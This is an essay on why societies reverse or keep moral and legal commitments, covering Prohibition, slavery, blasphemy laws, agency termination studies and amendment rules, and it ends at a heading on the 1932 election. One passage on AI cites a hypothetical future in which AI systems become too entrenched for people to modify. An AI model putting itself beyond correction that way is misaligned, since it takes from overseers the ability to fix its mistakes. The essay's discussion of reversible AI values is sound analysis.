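# How societies reverse moral and legal commitments, and why some reversals fail

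## What counts as reversing a commitment

States, courts and churches adopt moral rules, enforce or teach them for years, and sometimes undo them. The United States banned the making and sale of alcoholic drink in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. The British Parliament protected slavery in the colonies for more than a century, then voted in 1833 to abolish it. Other rules last long after most people have stopped believing in them, and a few come back after their opponents have won. Scholars in different fields have mostly studied separate parts of this subject. Political scientists who work on *policy termination* ask how governments deliberately end policies, programs and organizations, while constitutional lawyers study amendment and philosophers argue about whether moral progress exists. They all face the question of why a society that has come to regard a rule as a mistake sometimes gets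 rid of it and sometimes keeps it.

### Terms

A *commitment* is a moral rule or policy, such as the American ban on alcohol, that a state, court or church has formally adopted and enforces or teaches. A widespread dislike of drinking is not a commitment in this sense. A *reversal* formally undoes a commitment through repeal, overruling, abolition or changed teaching. For example, the Twenty-first Amendment to the US Constitution reversed the ban on alcohol by repealing the Eighteenth Amendment, which had established it.

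"Formal" matters in both definitions because practice can differ greatly from law. A law that nobody enforces but that has not been repealed is a *dead letter*. *Denmark* (Library of Congress, 2023) dates the last successful use of the Danish blasphemy clause to 1946, and parliament abolished the clause only in 2017. Letting a law become a dead letter does not reverse it, because it could still be enforced. In 2005 people could still ask Denmark's national prosecutor to bring a blasphemy case over a newspaper's cartoons of Muhammad. The prosecutor refused, but a different one might have agreed.

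A *failed reversal* is a case where a commitment survives even though many people are on record as judging it a mistake, or where it is reversed and later returns. American drug prohibition is the usual example of survival. A *reinstatement* is the return of a commitment after its reversal, in either its old form or a new one. For example, the US Supreme Court approved new death penalty laws in 1976, four years after it struck down the old ones. *Regret* is a recorded judgment that a commitment was a mistake, made by majorities in polls, official inquiries or the relevant experts. For example, a Swedish government inquiry recommended in 1999 that the state compensate people it had sterilized.

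The last two terms describe obstacles to reversal. A *veto point* is a person or body that can stop a change by refusing it, as the US Senate can with any federal law. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to undo than an ordinary law, by requiring a supermajority, declaring a clause unamendable or writing the rule into a treaty. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) cites an extreme attempt at entrenchment, the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but which was never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred further amendments on the matter.

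### Four outcomes

Well-documented cases fall into four rough groups, depending on whether anyone reversed the commitment, whether the reversal lasted, and whether the people who reversed it answered to voters and courts.

| Outcome | Commitment | Adopted | Reversed | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed and stayed reversed | Prohibition (United States) | 1919 | 1933 | – |
| | Slavery (British colonies) | 1600s | 1833 | – |
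| | Slavery (United States) | 1600s | 1865 | – |
| | Eugenic sterilization (Sweden) | 1934 | 1975 | – |
| Reversed and reinstated | Death penalty (United States) | 1600s | 1972 | 1976 |
| | Blasphemy law (Denmark) | 1930 | 2017 | 2023 |
| Kept despite regret | War on drugs (United States) | 1971 | – | – |
| Reversed from above in a closed system | Lysenkoism (Soviet Union) | 1948 | 1964–65 | – |
| | One-child policy (China) | 1980 | 2015 | – |

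Eugenic sterilization was the surgical sterilization, often forced, of people whom officials considered unfit to have children. Lysenkoism was the Soviet state's official rejection of genetics in favor of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Lysenkoism and the one-child policy are in a separate group because they were reversed in closed systems, where rulers face no competitive elections and critics cannot publish freely. Such systems lack most of the means by which the other reversals happened. The two cases could otherwise go in the top group, since neither has come back.

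The boundaries between the groups are less clear than they look in a table. The amendment that ended American slavery still allowed forced labor as punishment for a crime. When China replaced its one-child limit with a two-child limit in 2015, the state still claimed the authority to decide how many children people could have.

Denmark is the most disputed entry. In December 2023, after a summer of Qur'an burnings, its parliament made it a crime to treat a holy text "inappropriately" in public. The campaign group End Blasphemy Laws lists this on its page *Denmark* as a blasphemy law "reintroduced". Religion News Service reported that the government had said it had no plans to bring back the repealed clause. The new offense is narrower, covering physical abuse of a text, such as burning or stamping on it, and leaving cartoons lawful. It is also in a section of the penal code that protects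 Denmark's relations with foreign countries. But when parliament abolished the old clause, it explained that no special rules should shield religions from utterances, and six years later it created a special rule for religious texts. The new law is close enough to the old one to count as a return in another form, though a reader who defines a law by its purpose could reasonably move Denmark to the top group.

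### Reversal and moral progress

A reversal is a change of direction, whether or not the new direction is better, so the top of the table is not necessarily a list of societies correcting their mistakes. Prohibition and eugenic sterilization both began as reforms. Temperance campaigners, many of whom also campaigned for women's right to vote, wanted to protect families from drunken and violent husbands. Physicians, biologists and social reformers promoted sterilization as modern public health. An observer listing moral advances in 1919 might well have included the Eighteenth Amendment, for ending what they saw as a long and shameful tolerance of the saloon.

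People also disagree afterwards about whether a reversal was an improvement. Supporters of capital punishment think the American decision of 1976 corrected a judicial error, while opponents consider it a relapse. The Danish vote of 2023 caused a similar division. Religion News Service quoted the politician Inger Støjberg, who said the restriction on expression had no place in an enlightened society, and an imam in Aarhus who called the news a good message to Muslims.

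In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends the unfashionable view that social change is biased toward moral improvement, because institutions store what earlier generations learned and pass it on. He allows for episodes of decline and holds that many forms of progress are regressive in some respects. He adds that moral standards tighten faster than behavior improves, which can make real gains hard to see. Even if he is right about the long run, a particular reversal may not have been an improvement.

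The notion of regret lets us work without answering this question. We can check the record to see whether a Swedish inquiry recommended compensation, or whether most respondents in a poll called a policy a failure. People who disagree about the policy, or about the nature of morality, can still agree on the record. Williams writes for fellow moral realists, who think there are moral facts that a society can get wrong, while Sauer thinks moral progress needs no such facts. Both can agree on what a commission reported without giving up their views.

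This approach has drawbacks. Regret can fade. American support for the death penalty fell until the mid-1960s and then rose for almost thirty years, so a poll shows only what a majority thought at one date. Experts and the public can also disagree, in which case an accurate description has to specify who regrets the policy and who does not. And in a closed system, people may practice *preference falsification*, publicly stating a view they do not hold because of social or legal pressure. Polls taken under those conditions are weak evidence in either direction, so the remaining evidence is official admissions and what experts wrote once they could write freely.

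### What the historical record leaves out

Any study of reversals starts from errors that somebody recognized, and there is no obvious reason to think that these are most of them. Williams gives two arguments that they are not. One is inductive. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that its members took for decency; the Romans congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to have no such blind spots. (Williams says that he is no historian and offers part of this as an impression.)

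His other argument is arithmetical. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that current practice is acceptable on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, which leaves a 54 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how the possible errors are related. Some exclude each other, since a country cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 75 percent. If they all shared one root, so that either all occurred or none did, it would fall to 5 percent. Williams considers only the first kind of dependence. Still, questions as different as abortion, prisons and foreign aid would have to be very strongly connected to remove the worry.

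This limits what we can learn from history about a society's ability to correct itself. Let *r* be the share of mistaken commitments that people come to recognize, and *v* the share of recognized mistakes that they then undo. Setting aside mistakes that a society drops by accident, the share it corrects is *r* × *v*. Case studies provide evidence about *v* but almost none about *r*. If *v* is 80 percent, a society that recognizes half its mistakes corrects 40 percent of them, and one that recognizes a tenth corrects 8 percent, yet both could have equally impressive histories of reform.

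Even *v* is hard to estimate from famous cases. Eight of the nine rows in the table record a reversal, but this is partly because historians prefer to write about repeals, which have a date, a campaign and usually some heroes, than about years in which a legislature leaves an unpopular law alone. Denmark had seventy such years between its last blasphemy conviction and the repeal. We can better estimate how often reversal happens by taking all the laws adopted in some period and following each one forward.

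Hindsight is another problem, because people who know that something happened tend to think it had been likely all along. Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the Eighteenth Amendment, declared in 1930 that repeal had no chance. Repeal came three years later, and it is now easy to describe Prohibition's collapse as inevitable. An explanation of why a reversal succeeded is stronger if the same conditions were missing where a similar commitment survived, which is one reason to study the drug war alongside Prohibition.

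### The step-by-step argument

How well societies undo their mistakes bears on an old argument about how they should adopt values. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, contrasts two positions. A utopian works out what the ideal society would be and aims at it. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", which means fixing the most urgent problem and then moving on to the next. The main argument for Popper's approach is that generation after generation has been confident about the perfect society, and their descendants have found the designs appalling. Someone who expects to be wrong in the same way should avoid committing to a destination and take steps small enough to judge by their results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes one modest test of whether a step is an improvement,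 which is whether the new value addresses an error or omission in the old one.

Small steps protect against error only if people can reverse them. A series of irreversible steps leads to a fixed destination as surely as a utopian plan does, but without anyone having chosen it. Williams concludes that legislatures should make their policies easy to change, for instance with sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it vote to keep it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes something similar for major new laws and institutions, and cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Its example is Intelsat, the international satellite project, which governments founded on interim agreements and renegotiated within a decade. That is encouraging, though Intelsat was a bargain over telecommunications, and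 nobody's moral convictions depended on it.

Forethought does not think piecemeal repair is enough, because such repair gives no way of ranking many large problems that arrive together and may favor quick wins over long-term flourishing. Its essay instead proposes aiming for an intermediate condition in which society keeps its options open and people can reflect on their values. One version is the "long reflection", a stable period of debate before anyone does anything irreversible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past, and fears that any authority strong enough to protect such a period could itself stop values from changing. So this alternative also depends on whether the institutions that protect the debate can be reversed.

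The question arises for artificial intelligence because several proposals would have AI systems act on values that people adopt and revise step by step. An earlier, more utopian idea was coherent extrapolated volition, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes as a superintelligent system working out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and acting on that. *Positive Alignment* itself assumes no single endpoint. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that the goals people give to AI change as they identify moral mistakes, and Yang (2024), in *ProgressGym*, proposes training methods that track changing values over time. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company intends for its models, describes ideals that reflection may refine and an autonomy that grows as trust does, with humans able to correct errors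 in the meantime. All of this assumes that a mistaken step can be undone. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers some reason for optimism, since developers can retrain a language model more easily than anyone can reform a person. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the opposite, a hypothetical future in which people recognize by 2050 that AI systems neglect something important but find the systems too entrenched to modify. The ease of retraining does not rule this out, because somebody must first recognize the mistake and whoever controls the system must agree to correct it.

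## How often adopted laws and programs end

Political scientists began studying policy termination in the 1970s, when tight budgets gave governments a reason to look for ways to end programs. Early researchers mostly tried to explain why termination was so rare. Later researchers counted endings and found that government organizations end quite often, while laws that survive their first years tend to last for generations.

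### Why endings are hard

Peter deLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, noted that scholars had few cases to study because ending a program is emotionally unpleasant and politically difficult. He gave six reasons why policies and organizations last so long. One is intellectual reluctance, meaning that people do not like to admit that something they built has failed. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators found that outsiders had influenced the loans of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, recounts that both parties agreed with this finding. The Democrats, who held the White House, wanted to reorganize the agency, and the Republicans wanted to abolish it.

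Another reason is institutional permanence, meaning that founders design institutions to outlast them. The US Geological Survey dates from 1879. Republicans promised to close it in 1994, but it survived and took over most of the staff of the newer National Biological Service, which did close. DeLeon also pointed to what he called dynamic conservatism, in which the people who run an organization find new work for it when the old work runs out. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll 2017), a review of the field, cites the Australian Wheat Board, which began by selling wheat collectively for farmers and became an international grain trader before a scandal ended it.

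Coalitions also form against termination. Looking back after twenty years, deLeon (1997) observed in *Afterward* that self-interest brings unlikely allies together to save a program. Jordan Ragusa gives a recent example in *Undoing Past Policies*. Almost every Republican in Congress had voted against the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but 18 House Republicans whose districts gained from its clean-energy tax credits later asked their Speaker not to repeal them "prematurely". Congress still cut many of the credits short in 2025, so these coalitions do not always succeed.

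The last two reasons are legal obstacles and the cost of getting started. A president can close an agency that rests on an executive order, but needs Congress to close one that rests on a statute, and Lewis found that statutory agencies were about half as likely to end. As for cost, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress in 1996 that dismantling her department would raise spending at first and save little afterwards. She was defending her own department. Still, Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that US agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high, which makes sense if closing an agency costs money up front. (Other researchers have looked for this effect and found nothing.)

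Eugene Bardach, who wrote about termination a year before deLeon, focused more on the people who attempt it. He distinguished opponents, who think a policy is wrong, from economizers, who want its budget, and reformers, who need it gone to make room for something else. All of them may have to buy off the program's staff and clients. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, deLeon (1982) compared cost, inefficiency and ideology as grounds for ending programs, and judged ideology the most important. Later counts mostly support him.

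### Counting dead agencies

Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed the agencies within US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies, 148 had survived and 27, or 15 percent, had not. Lewis reports the result as 27 out of 421, but most of the 421 were founded after 1923 and so had less time in which to end.

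Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, to count every agency created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. He found 426, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives this as 62 percent, and other scholars have repeated the figure, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, as *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, reports. Carpenter and Lewis later removed temporary agencies, two courts and some bodies that did not belong in the data, which left 227 endings among 398 agencies. The resulting rate of 57 percent is probably the best figure to use.

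| Count | Organizations | What counts as an ending | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US agencies existing in 1923, checked in 1973 | Loss of continuous boundaries | 27 of 175 (15%) |
| Lewis | US agencies created 1946–1997 | Abolition, or a new name, location and function together | 251 of 426 (59%) |
| Carpenter and Lewis | The same, without temporary agencies | As above, with new staff and structure | 227 of 398 (57%) |
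| James and colleagues | UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 | End of the agency's governing structure | 109 of 153 (71%) |

The American results differ even more when converted to annual rates. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 4% ended in an average year, compared with about 0.3% of Kaufman's.

Much of this gap comes from sampling. Neither of Kaufman's lists would include an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950, or the Council on Economic Policy, which lasted from 1973 to 1974. Lists of the organizations that exist on given dates contain mostly durable ones, because fragile ones have already closed or will open and close between lists. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be more vulnerable than those inside a cabinet department.

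The rest of the gap comes from how researchers define an ending. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counts that as a death, though little may have changed for trucking and railway companies. Kuipers and colleagues compared twelve studies and found that the share of organizations that ended ranged from 37 to 75 percent. Scholars who see each reorganization as an act of political control tend to count even small changes as endings, while those who study how an institution adapts count only its disappearance.

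Governments may hardly ever give up a task even if many of their agencies end. For the study of reversals, this distinction matters more than the exact percentage of agencies that end. Lewis agrees that governments rarely give up tasks, but argues that an agency's structure still matters because it determines which politicians can influence the work.

### Politics and performance

Agencies end mainly when their opponents gain power. Lewis estimated that an agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was split. It was also more than twice as high in wartime, when presidents have more freedom to reorganize.

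Carpenter and Lewis proposed that politicians also learn about an agency's quality, which they cannot observe directly, from its occasional scandals and failures. In their model, closing an agency is costly and practically irreversible, so a politician should not act on the first bad news. The best rule is to close the agency when the accumulated bad news, measured against the average agency, passes *C* + *W*, where *C* is the cost of closing and *W* is the value of waiting to learn more. Since *W* is always positive, agencies survive for a while after the benefit of closing them exceeds the cost.

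This model predicts that a new agency is fairly safe at first, becomes more likely to be closed as evidence about it comes in, and grows safer again if it survives that scrutiny. An older theory held that agencies are in most danger at birth and grow steadily safer. The data fit the learning model better, with the risk peaking at about five years. But the same curve could appear if an agency's opponents needed a few years to win an election. Carpenter and Lewis tried to rule this out by controlling for changes of party, but they did not test whether closures followed scandals.

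British evidence counts against the idea that politicians are learning about performance when they close agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed UK executive agencies, which had published targets, from 1989 to 2012. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention, and the replacements performed no better. If closures were a way of correcting mistakes, one would expect at least some relationship between missed targets and closure, though the targets may have been poor measures of what ministers cared about.

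### A century of close votes

The survival of agencies is only a rough guide to the survival of laws, because a legislature can keep a law while changing the agency that enforces it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied laws directly, asking how much it matters decades later whether a policy passed.

It is hard to measure the effect of passing a policy by comparing policies that passed with policies that failed, because the ones that passed were usually more popular and would have had better prospects anyway. Freitas-Groff avoided this problem with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares only cases close to a cutoff. Suppose a measure wins 50.4 percent of the vote in one state and a similar measure wins 49.6 percent in another. Opinion in the two states is nearly the same, and rain on election day could have changed either result, but only the first state gets the law. With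 enough such pairs, any large difference in what happens next must come from whether the measure passed.

He began by collecting referendums held since 1900, in a selection of US states, that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. This gave him more than 800 policies. He then traced each one through the historical record to find out whether it, or some version of it, was in force in later years. A policy that lost but passed on another attempt counts as in force from then on, and a policy that won but was later repealed stops counting. Finally, he estimated the gap at the threshold:

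effect after *t* years = share in force among those that barely passed − share in force among those that barely failed

The gap between policies that barely passed and those that barely failed shrank at first, because many defeated measures passed within a few years or decades, and then leveled off. A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, against just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. In roughly four cases out of ten, then, the narrow result determined whether the policy was in force a century later, rather than merely bringing forward or delaying what voters were going to do anyway.

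Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of these results to falling *salience*, the attention that voters and politicians pay to an issue at a given time. Issues reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, so interest is likely to be lower afterwards. The losing side moves on, whether it wanted the law or opposed it, and the result stands because nobody is working to change it. In support of this, he found that policies persisted less if they affected many people directly or had attracted heavy news coverage before the campaign.

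He also tested several rival explanations. Policies with large effects on state budgets lasted as long as the others, which is evidence against the idea that laws survive because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Obsolete laws don't explain the gap either. It grew when he removed policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such laws.

A more serious rival explanation is that policies create their own supporters. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris 1995) presents a theory in which people who benefit from a policy adjust to it in ways that make them value it more. A company that builds a factory because of a tariff will fight harder for the tariff than it did before. Under this theory, a policy can survive even when another course would have left everyone better off. Political scientists call the broader process policy feedback, and it is a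 common explanation for the survival of drug prohibition. Freitas-Groff found no evidence of it in the referendums he studied, nor any sign that people changed their minds to match the law. But many ballot measures create no large group of beneficiaries, so his result is weaker evidence about spending programs.

Evidence from close votes has limits. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) argues that the effect of narrowly approved school spending referendums on house prices need not hold for lopsided ones, because places that vote decisively may differ in other ways. Freitas-Groff looked at states that require a supermajority, where a measure can have wide support and still only just pass, and found a similar pattern. His simulations suggest that the effect after a century is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55 percent support, since those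 tend to pass eventually. It also seems smaller for taxes and for bills in Congress, where supporters of a failed proposal can come back with a weaker version. The longest estimates describe only laws that voters considered in the early twentieth century, before about 1925, because later votes can't yet be followed for a hundred years.

### When the losers come back

Narrow defeats do not always last. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) applied the same method to 1,640 American municipal referendums on buying or protecting open land between 1988 and 2012. Over the next five years, towns that barely rejected a proposal held on average 0.47 more referendums than towns that barely approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the towns tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. Most of the extra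 referendums, about 0.3 of the 0.47, came in the first year.

This conflicts with Freitas-Groff's results less than it seems to. Nearly 40 percent of the narrowly defeated policies in his study also took effect eventually, and many of them passed soon after losing. Land conservation is an unusually easy cause to revive, because local advocates and officials who want money for land one year usually still want it the next. The towns were also adopting something they had turned down, which is easier than repealing a policy people have started to rely on.

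### The repeal window in Congress

In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Nate Birkhead classified bills from a 60-year period as new laws, amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills or repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass, even after controlling for other features of the bills. Ragusa's explanation is that sponsors of a repeal have much less to bargain with. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its contents and trade favors until they have a majority, but the only alternative a repeal offers is whatever came before the existing law. The party that passed the law also has a reason to defend it even if it works badly, since a repeal would be a victory for its rivals.

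The chance of repeal is highest in the ten years after a law passes, then drops sharply. This *repeal window* resembles the early period in which Freitas-Groff's gap shrinks. Ragusa thinks the window closes because interest groups and citizens come to depend on the law, which entrenches it, whereas Freitas-Groff thinks people stop paying attention. Both may be right, about different laws. A campaign that revives interest in a law has a fair chance if Freitas-Groff is right about that law, but if Ragusa is right, it will also mobilize the people who benefit from the law.

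Within the window, repeal depends mostly on whether the majority party's members rarely vote against each other and whether the party has just won control after a long time out of power, with a backlog of laws it wants to undo. Control of both Congress and the White House helps only a little, even though it matters a lot for agencies. Republicans met both conditions after the 1994 election, when they won both chambers for the first time in over forty years. In the following years, Congress repealed the national speed limit, the main federal program of cash welfare for families, and the Glass–Steagall rules that separated commercial from investment banking. By contrast, when Republicans controlled the government in 2017, they failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act after years of promising to, and settled for reducing the penalty for being uninsured to zero.

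All three laws repealed in the 1990s were well over ten years old. The speed limit dated from 1974 and the other two from the 1930s. The window describes the odds of repeal for an average law, but a party that has waited decades for power can evidently repeal older laws.

Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws to fix problems. Ragusa calls legislators' claims that they are getting rid of bad laws "cheap talk". That may be too harsh on individual legislators, who can sincerely believe that the other party's laws are bad. But the finding agrees with the British evidence on agencies. In both countries, a change in who held power predicted whether a law or agency would end better than signs of a problem did.

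### Moral commitments

None of these researchers chose policies for their moral content or recorded whether people had come to regret them. A law may last a century because people like it, so these figures do not measure the share of recognized mistakes that a society undoes.

Freitas-Groff's design comes closest to separating the two. He compares electorates that were almost evenly divided on the same kinds of question and finds that, a century later, they often have opposite laws. Unless opinion in each place has drifted to match its law, some of these electorates must have a law they would not choose today.

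Freitas-Groff found similar persistence across policy topics and across the political spectrum, which suggests that laws on moral questions last about as long as other laws. But he also found less persistence on issues that drew more attention. Laws on abortion or the death penalty, which draw a great deal of attention, may therefore be less persistent than moral rules that draw almost none, such as Denmark's blasphemy clause during its decades of disuse.

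The best-known reversals of moral commitments fit the repeal window badly. Prohibition ended 14 years after the states ratified it, China's one-child limit after 35 years, Sweden's sterilization law after 41 and the Danish blasphemy clause after 87. The reinstatements fit much better, since the American death penalty came back after four years and the Danish protection of holy texts after six. A few famous cases prove little, but this pattern is what we should expect if salience matters. Just after a reversal, the losing side is still organized and angry. A commitment that has stood for fifty years has usually outlasted its original opponents, so someone has to make it an issue again before anyone will vote to undo it.

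## Amendment rules and the repeal of Prohibition

A legislature can repeal an ordinary law by majority vote. To change a constitution, most countries require a supermajority, a referendum or the consent of regional governments. Americans have repealed a constitutional amendment only once, in 1933, when the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition by repealing the Eighteenth. Most people who knew the amendment rules had thought repeal was impossible.

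### The arithmetic of Article V

Under Article V of the US Constitution, two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it, through either their legislatures or specially elected conventions. Two thirds of the states can also call a national convention to propose amendments, but they never have. There were 48 states in 1933, so ratification took 36 of them, and any 13 could prevent it by doing nothing.

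Those 13 states could be very small. The historian David Kyvig (1979), in *Repealing National Prohibition*, puts the combined population of the 13 smallest states in 1920 at about five million. The country had about 106 million people, so states with roughly 5 percent of the population could have kept Prohibition in force. One chamber of a state legislature can block ratification, and bare majorities in just over half of the districts, or about a quarter of the state's voters, can elect a majority of that chamber. In theory, then, about 1.25 percent could have been enough. This was never likely, because the smallest states did not all favor Prohibition, but its opponents did worry about small numbers of legislators. Jouett Shouse, who led the main repeal organization, warned that 132 state senators in 13 states could defeat repeal.

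A threshold that makes a rule hard to adopt also makes it hard to remove, as a simple model shows. Let *s* be the share of voters or states that favor a rule, and *q* the share needed to change the constitution. Supporters can adopt the rule when *s* ≥ *q*. Opponents can remove it when 1 − *s* ≥ *q*, or *s* ≤ 1 − *q*. If *q* is three quarters, nothing changes while support is between 25 and 75 percent. A ban adopted with 76 percent support stays in the constitution even if support falls to 30 percent, while another ban with 70 percent support cannot get in. Within that range, the constitution reflects whichever side last reached three quarters, perhaps during a short burst of enthusiasm decades earlier. For an ordinary law, *q* is one half and the range disappears.

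Defenders of entrenchment usually argue that some rules need protection from temporary majorities. A right to criticize the government offers little protection if 51 percent of legislators can cancel it when they are angry. A high threshold should also keep out some bad rules, because their sponsors have to persuade people from different regions and parties. But a bad rule can still pass, as Prohibition easily did, and the threshold then protects it as well as it protects any right.

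### Unamendable clauses

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, its constitution since 1949, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1, which protects human dignity, or of Article 20, which makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. It also protects the division of the country into states and their part in making federal law. The drafters had seen a supermajority requirement fail in March 1933, when Hitler's government, with Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, won the two-thirds vote it needed under the Weimar constitution to make laws without parliament.

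The Corwin Amendment of 1861 would have protected slavery from later amendments in the same way. Congress passed it hoping to keep slave states in the Union, and the Senate vote of 24 to 12 was exactly the two-thirds required. Only a handful of states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. In 1865 the states instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

The Corwin Amendment might not have worked as intended, because it did not forbid its own repeal. Abolitionists could have proposed to delete it first and abolish slavery afterwards. German lawyers debate a similar question about Article 79(3), which does not list itself among the provisions it protects, though most think it is protected by implication. Article V itself contained a temporary restriction of this kind, which barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import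 of slaves.

### Rules and habits

In 1994, the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the American states and about thirty countries and found that those with more demanding amendment rules amended their constitutions less often. But in 2015, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that a country's habits predicted its amendment rate better than its rules did. They measured habit, which they call amendment culture, by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. This measure is rough, since a country's party system or the length of its constitutions could also make it amend often, and "culture" may cover several causes.

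American history gives some support to the view that habits matter. The country adopted no amendments for 43 years after 1870, then adopted four between 1913 and 1920, the third of which was Prohibition. Article V stayed the same throughout, but reformers came to see amendment as a normal way of getting what they wanted.

### How Prohibition entered the Constitution

Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, by 65 votes to 20 in the Senate and 282 to 128 in the House. Neither major party had ever endorsed it. In *Constitutional Choices*, the political scientists Aaron Ley and Cornell Clayton explain that the issue split both parties. Among Democrats, for example, southern Protestants tended to be "dry" (in favor of a ban) and northern immigrants "wet" (against it). Party leaders therefore kept quiet, which left individual members of Congress exposed to pressure from the Anti-Saloon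 League, a lobby that supported dry candidates of any party and campaigned against wet ones.

Wayne Wheeler, the Anti-Saloon League's strategist, wanted the amendment passed before the 1920 census, which he expected to move about forty House seats to wet cities. The First World War helped him because many brewers were of German descent and brewing used grain that the army needed. The liquor industry defended itself badly, partly because some brewers expected the ban to cover only spirits and to bring them new customers.

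Ratification was even quicker. Twenty-nine legislatures approved the amendment in January 1919, and 46 of the 48 eventually did. Many legislatures gave rural districts, which were mostly dry, far more seats than their populations justified. With so many states in favor, this imbalance probably affected the speed of ratification more than the result. But nobody can be sure because, as the governor of Vermont pointed out in 1933, voters never had a chance to decide the question directly.

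Many supporters also got a stricter law than they had expected. In *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions*, a legal history, Ethan Davis (2008) notes that only 11 states had complete bans in 1918. Another 12 let residents bring in liquor for their own use. The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining the term, and the law Congress passed in 1919 to enforce it, the Volstead Act, covered beer and wine.

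People began breaking the law at once. Within two years, Davis reports, the government estimated that bootlegging was a billion-dollar business, and gangs in many cities were fighting over it. Some states stopped helping to enforce Prohibition. Montana's voters repealed their state's enforcement law in 1926, and Wisconsin's did so in 1929 with 63 percent of the vote.

In huge mail-in polls by the magazine *Literary Digest*, the share of respondents who wanted outright repeal of Prohibition rose from 21 percent in 1922 to 40 percent in 1930. But even in 1922, about 61 percent wanted either repeal or a weaker law that allowed beer and wine. The samples were not representative, so the exact figures are unreliable. If they are even roughly right, though, entrenchment cannot be the only reason Prohibition lasted. Congress could have legalized weak beer at any time with an ordinary majority by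 changing the Volstead Act's definition of "intoxicating", but it did not do so until March 1933. One likely reason is that Congress failed to redistribute House seats after the 1920 census, so the new wet members that Wheeler feared arrived ten years late.

### The repeal organizations

Entrenchment also helped Prohibition by discouraging its opponents. Elihu Root, the lawyer who represented the brewers before the Supreme Court, conceded that nobody would ever repeal the amendment. Kyvig describes how the liquor industry then gave up. Brewers turned to soft drinks, ice cream and cheese, or closed.

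The opposition that lasted came from people with no stake in the liquor trade. William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) in late 1918, too late to affect ratification. He objected to federal power. He thought drinking was a matter for states and towns, and that the Constitution was no place for rules about it. This argument was useful because people who disapproved of drinking could also accept it.

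The AAPA made little progress for years. In December 1927 a group of wealthy businessmen and politicians, among them Pierre du Pont, the retired chairman of General Motors, met in Washington and decided to rebuild it around the single goal of repeal. They gave it money and a research department, which published figures on the costs of the ban. They had less success recruiting women, whom both sides expected to support Prohibition almost unanimously.

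Pauline Sabin, a Republican organizer from New York, had favored the Eighteenth Amendment because she thought it would help her two sons. By the late 1920s she believed that it was teaching children to despise the law, and that speakeasies (illegal bars) sold liquor to teenagers whom a licensed saloon would have turned away. At a congressional hearing in 1928 she heard the president of the Women's Christian Temperance Union declare, "I represent the women of America!" Sabin decided to prove her wrong, and in 1929 she founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform (WONPR). It argued against the ban on the same grounds the temperance movement had used to support it, the protection of home and children.

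The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform (WONPR) reported 100,000 members within a year of its founding and 1.5 million by the end of 1933. Kyvig warns that these claims are hard to verify, but the WONPR was certainly much larger than the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA). William Stayton, the AAPA's founder, later called the men of the movement "defeatist" and credited women with repeal (National Geographic, 2020).

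### The election of 1932

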